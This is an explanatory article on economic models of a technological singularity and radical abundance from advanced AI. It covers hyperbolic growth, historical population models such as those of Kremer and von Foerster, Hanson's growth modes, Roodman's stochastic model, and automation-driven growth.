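# Economic theories of a technological singularity and radical abundance from advanced AI

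## What an economic singularity and radical abundance mean

An economic singularity, in the strict sense, is a finite date at which a mathematical model of economic growth reaches infinite output. More loosely, it means any sharp and lasting rise in growth caused by technology. Radical abundance is a state in which most goods and services that people now work to afford cost very little. Discussion of both ideas now centres on artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could do everything workers do, an economy could build its own workforce, and in many standard growth models that alone would make growth speed up.

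Economists disagree about how likely an economic singularity is. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) surveys the models and finds outcomes ranging from a fall in the growth rate to infinite output at a finite date. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects hard-to-automate tasks to delay the large gains. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested US data for signs of a singularity and concluded that it was not near. The disagreement is partly about facts and assumptions, and partly due to people using the same words for different claims.

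### Output, productivity and the 2% record

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods avoids double counting, so statisticians include a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. Statisticians adjust for inflation when they measure growth. GDP per person is close to average income, because what buyers pay for a product becomes someone's wage, profit or rent.

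Output can rise because an economy has more workers, because it has more capital (machines, buildings, computers), or because it uses both better. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the last of these: output per combined unit of labour and capital. A common way to write it is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A is TFP. If firms compete and pay each input what it adds to output, the exponent α equals capital's share of national income. Trammell and Korinek put that share at about one third in developed countries, where it has been roughly constant. The remaining two thirds or so is the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers.

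Economists cannot observe A directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that capital and labour do not account for. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. Capital accounts for a third of 3%, or 1 point, and labour for two thirds of 1%, or 0.67 points, which leaves TFP growth of 1.33%. This is close to the average of 1.3% a year that Nordhaus gives for US private business between 1949 and 2014. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes measurement error and anything else that the measures of capital and labour miss.

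The benchmark for claims about faster growth is the record of the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a nearly twentyfold increase. Growth has been surprisingly steady. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that period without changing the long-run rate. Jones offers the pessimistic interpretation that growth might have slowed without those inventions, and that AI may be the next one to keep it at 2% for a while longer.

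### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let A now stand for any growing quantity, such as technology or total output. Much of the theory comes down to one equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

Here k is a constant, and the power p determines how strongly the stock's increase depends on its current size. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p−1).

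If p is one, the growth rate is k however large A becomes. This is exponential growth, and each doubling takes the same time. If p is below one, the growth rate falls as A gets bigger. For example, if growth starts at 2% a year and p is one half, the first three doublings take about 41, 59 and 83 years. If p is above one, the growth rate rises as A gets bigger. This is hyperbolic growth, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

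In double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential growth but slower than hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage each year. No fixed value of p produces this on its own, but setting p to one and letting k increase exponentially does. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derive it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* from an economy in which machines perform every task in making goods. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and its growth rate depends on each machine's productivity, which steady technical progress keeps raising.

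The table starts all three kinds of growth at 2% a year and gives the time that each successive doubling takes.

| Doubling | Exponential (p = 1) | Double exponential (growth rate rises 2% a year, from 2% to 2.04% and so on) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35 years | 26 years | 25 years |
| 2nd | 35 years | 17 years | 12.5 years |
| 3rd | 35 years | 13 years | 6.3 years |
| 4th | 35 years | 10 years | 3.1 years |
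| 5th | 35 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 10th | 35 years | 4.6 years | 18 days |
| All doublings together | never ends | never ends | 50 years |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … adds up to 50 years. The double exponential doublings also get shorter, but too slowly for their total time to be finite. The two columns barely differ in the first row, so it would take very clean data to tell them apart after only one doubling.

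Aghion and colleagues write the power as 1 + φ, set k to one, and find that A passes every finite value before the date 1/(φ × A₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. Since A₀^φ is the initial growth rate, the waiting time is one divided by the product of φ and that rate. If growth starts at 2%, the wait is 50 years when φ = 1 and 500 years when φ = 0.1. Showing that growth is hyperbolic is therefore not enough to show that dramatic change is close.

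### Three claims that share one word

The mildest claim described as a "singularity" is that growth rises and then settles at a higher, finite rate. Trammell and Korinek cite the precedent of the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. A move from 2% to 10% would be a very large change of this kind, but it would not involve a mathematical singularity.

The other two claims are what Aghion and colleagues call growth explosions. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate increases without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The double exponential column above is Type I and the hyperbolic column is Type II. In their models, full automation of goods production leads to a Type I explosion, and full automation of research can lead to a Type II explosion. The novelist and computer scientist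 Vernor Vinge seems to them to predict Type II, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gives a date around 2045, seems to them to expect Type I.

Only Type II is a singularity in the mathematical sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers on AI beyond human level, makes the same point and adds that people now use the word for any rapid take-off, including exponential ones. Trammell and Korinek mostly avoid the word for that reason.

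Modellers read the infinity as the point where the model fails, not as a forecast, because something the equations leave out must have taken over by then. Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules out both infinite output and exponential growth that continues for ever, so ordinary growth theory has this defect too. They take seriously a path that resembles the explosive one for some time, until land, energy or another limit binds. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to usually produce an S-shaped curve, with growth rates falling well before the singular date. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also caution in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that a prediction of this sort applies the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

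Still, a model can describe a large economic change before it breaks down. On the hyperbolic path in the table, the growth rate reaches 30% after about 47 years, when output is 15 times its starting level, and output becomes infinite three years later. If physical limits stopped growth at 20 times the starting level, the mathematical singularity would never happen, but the economy would still have been transformed. It is therefore more useful to debate how far up the curve an economy could get.

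### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of von Neumann by his fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The passage does not explain how this would happen or mention intelligent machines.

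The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

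Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. If each machine designed a better successor but every improvement took longer than the last, progress could continue without an explosion. Aghion and colleagues apply the growth equation to machine intelligence and find that it becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above zero. If φ is below zero, the machines keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate. They also point out that an intelligence explosion need not cause an explosion in output, because production involves physical tasks as well as mental ones.

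A second argument, about speed, has the same form as the hyperbolic column. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short 1996 version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work its designers experience. Once the designers are computers, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so the infinite sequence fits into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the sequence at some point, but thinks human brains are probably far from the physical limits on speed or intelligence. He also separates the two arguments, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

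Vinge used the word "singularity" for these ideas in 1983 and spread it with a 1993 essay. Economists took longer to engage with them. Herbert Simon, an economist and computing pioneer, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, but he expected productivity to rise without any great acceleration. Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs are hard to reconcile, because productivity growth should speed up a great deal if computers can duplicate people. Nordhaus's 2015 paper turned the futurists' idea into a growth model in which economic growth accelerates sharply once computing crosses some boundary. The model is Type I because its growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at each date.

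### What a growth rate does to income

Small-looking differences in annual growth compound into very different worlds within a generation.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

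For AI to double incomes in 15 years, they would have to grow 4.7% a year, more than twice the American average since 1870. A tenfold increase over the same period would require growth of 16.6% a year.

Economists usually reserve the term "explosive growth" for still faster growth of about 30% a year, roughly ten times the world's present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest previous annual value. They compare output with its previous peak to exclude recoveries. If a disaster cut output by 40% and the world rebuilt everything the next year, output would grow by 67% but only return to its earlier level. The 30% threshold is a convention, and nothing in the models changes at that rate. An economy growing at 16.6% a year would fall below it but still make people a hundred times richer in 30 years. Some authors instead call any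 growth faster than exponential "explosive".

The growth rate from a one-off gain in output depends on how long the gain takes as well as on its size. Suppose automation raises output tenfold and then has no further effect. Output grows 4.7% a year if the gain takes 50 years, but 58% a year, far past the threshold, if it takes five. Erdil and Besiroglu use this point to argue that a large enough rise in the level of output could produce explosive growth for a while, even if some economists are right that AI will not change the long-run growth rate.

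### Why abundance is a separate claim

Abundance depends on what people can afford, not on how fast the economy is growing, so an economy can reach it slowly. At 2% a year, income rises a hundredfold in about 230 years without any acceleration. John Maynard Keynes had something like this in mind in a 1930 essay that Nordhaus discusses. He imagined people eight times better off in a hundred years and thought that "the economic problem may be solved". That requires growth of 2.1% a year, the ordinary American pace. How rich people must be to have abundance also depends partly on what they come to want, and Nordhaus, writing near the end of Keynes's hundred years, saw no sign that people had had their fill of goods or leisure.

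One kind of good can also become almost free while total growth hardly changes. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, yet American incomes kept growing at close to 2% a year. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, describes a similar case from Jones's work. Software is about 2% of the US economy. If AI pushed its price to zero, people would use much more of it and output would rise, but only to a limited extent, because they would still need food, housing and energy, and AI creates no new land. Vinge drew a related distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity, and without it he expected only a "glut of technical riches" that society would never properly absorb.

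An economy can also grow without creating abundance. GDP includes investment, so an economy that put nearly all its extra output into more machines, power stations and data centres could grow very fast for years while households saw little of it. It also matters who owns the capital. In the 2023 version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that wages under full automation could rise or fall, because output would soar while labour's share of it collapsed. If output rose tenfold and labour's share dropped from two thirds to one twentieth, total wages would fall by a quarter.

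## Whether growth has been accelerating throughout history

The American record of 2% growth a year covers only 150 years. Over longer periods, growth has sped up. According to figures compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), world population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

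Some economists conclude that faster-than-exponential growth is the historical norm and that the steady growth of recent generations is the exception. If they are right, a sharp acceleration due to AI would continue an old pattern. The argument depends on a mechanism that makes growth speed up and on data good enough to show that it did so in the way the mechanism implies.

### The loop from people to ideas and back

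The mechanism starts with what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use its design. A larger population has more potential inventors, and each invention can benefit everyone. For most of history, the extra output went mainly into feeding more people, as Thomas Malthus described, and living standards hardly rose. The larger population then produced more ideas, and the cycle repeated.

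Kremer wrote this down as a short model. Output Y depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land, which he sets to one:

Y = A × P^α

Because α is below one, putting more people on the same land lowers income per person. Kremer assumes that population rises when income per person is above some level ȳ and falls when income is below it. In the simplest version it adjusts at once, so each level of technology supports exactly one population:

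P = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's share of output, 1−α, is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. To close the loop, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. With g as research productivity per person,

growth rate of A = g × P

and combining the last two equations gives

growth rate of P = g/(1−α) × P

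The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic case from the previous section with the power p equal to two. Growth is slower but still hyperbolic under the less generous assumption that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate is then proportional to roughly P^(2/3), where P is population.

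### Kremer's evidence

Kremer compared population with its subsequent growth rate over 37 periods since one million BC. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and the fitted line implied nearly zero growth at zero population, as the equation requires. When he estimated the exponent on population instead of fixing it at one, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

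The same pattern could arise if existing technology led to more technology and population merely followed. Kremer rejects this explanation because it would require the growth rate of technology to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen about eightfold, but it did not come close to doing so.

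He also found a natural experiment in the melting ice that raised the seas around 10,000 BC and cut several regions off from one another for more than ten thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
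| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Australia's people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

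This is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and they differed in much besides size. The model also matches the regions' ranking better than their population densities. When Kremer sets the strength of the loop to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated figure. It also needs a loop more than six times as strong as the one in his regressions. He suggests that errors in the early population figures, among other things, may explain part of the gap.

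### The doomsday date of 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers had fitted the same kind of curve a generation before Kremer. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began from the observation that exponential growth treats people as if they had no effect on each other. Two towns that each grow by 2% a year make up a country that grows by 2% a year, whatever its size. Real people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's innovations, which speeds it up. The three therefore let the growth rate depend on population. They used 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and the best fit, as Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, made the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. In that case

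population = constant / (t* − t)

where t* is the date of infinity. Each time the remaining wait halves, population doubles. Their estimate of t* was Friday, 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster meant the equation as an attention-getting illustration, not a literal prediction, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. The article quotes his remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". The table compares a curve of this form, drawn through the 1950 population, with the actual population.

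| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 28 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | a little over 8 |

The curve predicted world population well for three decades, and if anything its predictions were too low. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the population growth rate had already peaked. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and the rate has since fallen by half. A month before the doomsday date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, observed that world population remained finite and that hyperbolic growth was back "as a hypothesis about software".

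Any later extrapolation could fail in the same way. The curve fitted two thousand years of estimates and then thirty years of new data, but it still went badly wrong because the relationship behind it changed.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

As an alternative to smooth acceleration, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) proposed in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that the economy grows at a constant rate for very long periods and occasionally switches to a much faster one. He used DeLong's (1998) series of world output back to one million BC, which was estimated largely from population, and replaced its oldest figures with newer estimates. In Hanson's preferred version, a new growth mode can either displace the old one, which makes the switch sudden, or work alongside it, which makes the switch gradual.

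| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Date it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The switch to farming was sharp, while the switch to industry was slow. Hanson thinks this makes sense, because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry. He suggests that faster growth did not come earlier because a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

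Each switch made growth well over a hundred times faster. If another switch did the same, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. A later version, Hanson (2000), puts the doubling time in days. The date of the switch is much less certain. Depending on how he measures the length of a mode, Hanson gets either 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, or dates between 2067 and 2120. He suggests that computers replacing most human labour could cause the switch, and he modelled such an economy separately. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to examine whether a still faster mode might follow.

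Hanson's curves fit the data more closely than a hyperbola does, with an average error below 2% compared with 10%, but they also have more adjustable parameters. His forecast is based on only two or three past transitions and on a 6.3-year doubling time for industry, which means growth of almost 12% a year. World output has never grown that fast for long, and its latest doubling took 19 years. Hanson's explanation is that the transition to industry is still under way. When he simply adds exponentials together instead, industry doubles output every 15 years, which is closer to the record, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. This simpler version also did better in a test using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold and the actual figure was 37-fold.

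### Roodman's model with random shocks

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have lasting effects, because a smaller economy in one century is a worse starting point for the next. Earlier fits mostly treated such events as errors around a curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built them into the growth process. The manuscript dates from June 2020, and he posted it as a preprint in May 2026. His equation for gross world product Y is

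dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is output that people reinvest in whatever makes the economy productive. The δ term is steady depreciation, and dW is a random shock at each instant. The exponent B is the power p from the previous section minus one, so growth tends to be hyperbolic if B is above zero. Kremer's population equation corresponds to a B of one.

Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (four million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He then chose the parameters that made each observation most probable given the one before it, which gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a cruder analysis of DeLong's series, implies a similar range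 of 0.5 to 0.75.

With these parameters, Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the equation is right, so it doesn't measure how likely an explosion is.

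The date is fairly stable for world output. Starting the series a million years ago moves it to 2041 or 2060, depending on how many observations since 1950 he includes. Raising or lowering the early figures by their estimated margin of error keeps it between 2043 and 2050. If he uses population instead of output, the median year is 2175.

Roodman also shows where the model fails. He fitted it only to the data before each date and checked how probable the next observation was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions each time, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model's ordinary randomness can explain. Since 1960 growth has been slower than the model predicts, and the gap has widened. In a rough calculation using the waiting-time formula from the previous section, with B in place of φ, a 28-year wait from 2019 implies that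 the world economy was already growing by about 6.5% a year, but its average since 2000 had been 3.7%. At 3.7%, the formula gives a date in the late 2060s, and a later one if growth keeps falling short.

Roodman interprets the exercise as a sign that the world economy may be unstable, not as a forecast that output will become infinite in 2047. Robert Solow's standard growth model produces steady growth because it takes fixed growth rates for technology and population as given. When Roodman lets output feed back into every input, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays.

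In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. If the economy keeps investing the same share of its income, it then adds four units to each input, taking each from two to six. Inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth can accelerate like this even if each discovery makes the next one harder, because a richer economy can pay for more research.

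Instability can also lead to collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up to his model, output again shot up, but then exhausted the resources and fell to nothing. He thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause of the next acceleration.

### Whether the early data can support a curve

All of these results depend on estimates of population in the distant past. Ben Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

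Using several datasets does not help much, because they share sources. Kremer, DeLong, Hanson and Roodman all rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history for most of the period before 1900. The economic historian Angus Maddison, the usual source for early output, also drew heavily on the atlas for his pre-1500 figures, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

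Kremer argued that random errors in the population data should hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have pictured history as bursts of growth followed by plateaus, so their guesses should not favour a smooth acceleration. But a single error in the wrong place can still make growth appear to accelerate. Kremer's series has 170 million people in the year 1. If the true figure was 255 million, population grew by about 0.042% a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.034% a year over the next fifteen hundred, so the acceleration before 1500 disappears.

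Garfinkel thinks that a one-off transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution explains the historical record at least as well as continuous acceleration since the beginning of agriculture. Archaeological data, which he considers better grounded than the standard series, are weak evidence against continuous acceleration. Based on some reading about the history of agriculture, he also suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation drove early growth. If the modern rise in growth was a one-time event with its own causes, it gives less reason to expect another.

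Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals one, as in Kremer's model, when the important question is whether B is above zero. The mathematics supports him, since any positive B makes growth hyperbolic. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, well below Kremer's value. A small B can still mean a very long wait before a singularity, though, and the reply does not improve the early data. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he did not find this reassuring. If each of Hanson's modes is a hundred times faster than the last and the pattern continues, the ever-shorter modes also lead to a singularity.

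A commenter on Garfinkel's essay also objected that a series of separate exponentials fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. Kremer's figures support this, with population growth rising from about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.8% around 1900 and 2% in 1960. So the evidence for continuous acceleration is good for roughly 450 years and poor before that. It shows that growth rates can change by a large factor, but it is too weak to establish a law that would predict when the next change will happen.

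### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Under Kremer's simplest equation, a world population of eight billion would grow by about 4% a year, but the actual rate is about 1%. The fuller version of his model explains why the acceleration had to end even without famine or a shortage of land.

In that version, population takes time to respond to income. Technology improves at the rate g × P, so it improves faster and faster as population grows. Population growth would have to keep accelerating too to stop income per person from rising, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Once population can't keep up with technology, income per person rises. At low incomes this increases population growth because fewer people die young, but at higher incomes it reduces population growth because time spent raising children costs more in lost wages, and parents have fewer children and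 educate them for longer. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

This demographic transition cut the link from more output to more people. How technology grows afterwards depends on how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. If technology's growth rate depends only on the number of people, a constant population can keep it improving at a constant rate. If ideas get harder to find, lasting progress requires a growing number of researchers. In an example from Kremer, technology improves twice as fast as population grows, so 1% population growth gives 2% technical progress, and progress eventually stops if the population stops growing.

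The United States does not fit this account. Its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Roodman argues that economists can explain acceleration more naturally than steady growth, so the steady period could be a pause of a century or two. It could also be the start of a permanent slowdown.

AI could restore the loop if machines did the work that a growing population once did. Economists call an input accumulable if spending more output on it produces more of it. Machines are accumulable, and people were too under Malthusian conditions, since more food meant more people. Richer societies today do not use extra income to raise more workers and inventors. If AI systems could do the work of both, extra output could buy more AI systems, and the loop would run from output to machines to ideas and back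 to output. It could also run faster than before. AI Impacts notes that output could hardly double much more often than every 10 to 20 years if it had to wait for population growth, and that machines able to replace human labour might remove this limit.

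## Growth when machines replace workers in production

Economists can study the first half of the loop, from output to machines, without the second, from machines to ideas. If machines took over the work of producing goods and services while research stayed as it is, growth could rise a great deal even without machines making any discoveries.

### Why extra capital usually brings diminishing returns

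Solow's growth model combines the production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α) with a rule for how capital grows. Each year people save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the existing capital wears out:

growth rate of K = s × Y/K − δ

Here Y/K is annual output per unit of capital. If the number of workers is fixed, this ratio falls as capital builds up, because a second lorry adds little when there is only one driver.

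In an economy that saves 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and starts with capital worth three years' output, capital grows by 25%/3 − 5%, or 3.3%, in the first year. With α at one third, output grows by only 1.1%, and by less each year after that. Growth stops once capital is worth five years' output, because replacing worn-out machines then uses up all the saving. By then capital has slightly more than doubled, but output has risen by only 29%.

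Real economies keep growing because technology improves. If total factor productivity (TFP, or A) grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. This is more than g because people invest part of the extra output in new capital, which raises output further. With α at one third and TFP growing 1.3% a year, output per worker grows just under 2% a year, which is the historical rate in the United States.

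Aghion and colleagues describe the economist Joseph Zeira's version of this model, in which α is the share of tasks that machines do. By the same formula, growth would be 2.6% a year if machines did half the tasks and 13% if they did nine tenths. They note that two centuries of automation have not raised growth in this way, so the model is incomplete.

### Machines that can do every job

If machines can do everything workers do, doubling the machines doubles the workforce and its equipment together. Every input is now accumulable, and diminishing returns disappear:

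Y = q × K

growth rate = s × q − δ

where q is the output that a unit of machine capital yields in a year. Economists call this an AK model, because they usually write A where this formula has q. The table keeps saving at 25% and depreciation at 5%.

| Machine capital needed for one unit of annual output | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.71 | 30% |

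Full automation therefore leads to fast growth only if machine workers are cheap enough. Suppose a robot produces $50,000 of output a year. The economy grows by 3.3% a year if the robot and everything it works with cost $150,000, and by 20% if they cost $50,000.

Nobody has a good estimate of this cost. Latham-Proença (2026) does not attempt one in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the funder Coefficient Giving, because the capital would include robots, data centres, power systems, factories, mines and the machinery to reproduce them all.

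Steady technical progress raises q, which produces double exponential growth. With progress of 1.3% a year, an economy that needs three units of capital per unit of output grows by 4.6% a year at first, by 13% after a little over 50 years, and by 30% after more than a century. An economy that needs only one unit starts at 21% and reaches 30% in about 23 years. Machines could also improve faster than 1.3% a year. Trammell and Korinek argue that once labour no longer limits output, it becomes worthwhile to direct research at making machines more productive.

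They also show that full automation requires only machines that can do all work at some price, even a high one. As an economy accumulates equipment, wages rise until even an expensive robot is worth building. In their example, where capital's share of income is one third, a robot that costs $1 million and replaces one worker becomes worth building once there is $500,000 of equipment per worker.

### How easily machines must stand in for people

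Complete replacement is the extreme case. More generally, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1% more expensive relative to machines. The table shows output as one worker gets more machines, with both inputs weighted equally at the start.

| Machines | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
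|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 | 501 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds 2 units, however many machines there are. At an elasticity of one, output has no ceiling, but output per machine falls towards zero, so depreciation eventually stops growth unless technology improves. Above one, capital alone can sustain growth because output per machine never falls below a certain floor, which is a quarter of a unit when the elasticity is 2. At that elasticity, an economy with 25% saving and 5% depreciation could grow for ever without technical progress, but only by about 1.25% a year. The growth rate also depends on the cost of machines.

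Trammell and Korinek cite an evidence review that finds today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one or lower. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that treating AI capital as a perfect substitute for workers requires an elasticity far above existing estimates.

Those estimates come from economies in which many tasks still need people, so they may be a poor guide to full automation. A machine can fully replace a person within a task even when the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for each other. As long as some tasks need people, machines and people therefore look like complements in economy-wide data, but they become perfect substitutes once machines can do every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this change as gradual, with machines taking over more tasks as capital and data accumulate. Growth is finite if only one of the two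 accumulates but unbounded if both do, even if capital and labour start as complements.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, economist Matt Clancy and research scientist Tamay Besiroglu disagree about how much past automation tells us about growth under advanced AI. Clancy notes that machines have already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human computers. Firms could build as many of those machines as they liked, but American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Besiroglu replies that each of those technologies automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere. He argues that AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, and that its supply would grow with investment. Both think explosive growth would probably require automation to speed up or become complete. The historical record is good evidence that gradual automation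 doesn't make growth surge, but it contains no case of complete automation.

### Hanson's estimates

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put numbers on the argument in 2001. Output in his model depends on labour, computers and other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. These add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose this to keep his estimates conservative. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The growth rate is then

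(technology growth + 0.25 × population growth + 0.02 × rate of computer price fall) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

which comes to 4.3% a year. At first, machines able to replace workers cost too much to build. Once they are cheap enough, firms build as many as they want, and the number of people no longer limits the supply of labour. Labour's exponent of 0.25 then moves to the computer term:

(technology growth + 0.27 × rate of computer price fall) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

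Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months, although wages eventually fall.

Falling computer prices account for about nine tenths of the numerator in the second formula. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be 25%. If they stopped falling, growth would be 4.3%, the same as before machines replaced workers. Hanson's high growth estimate therefore depends on computer prices continuing to fall at their historical pace after computers make up most of the workforce.

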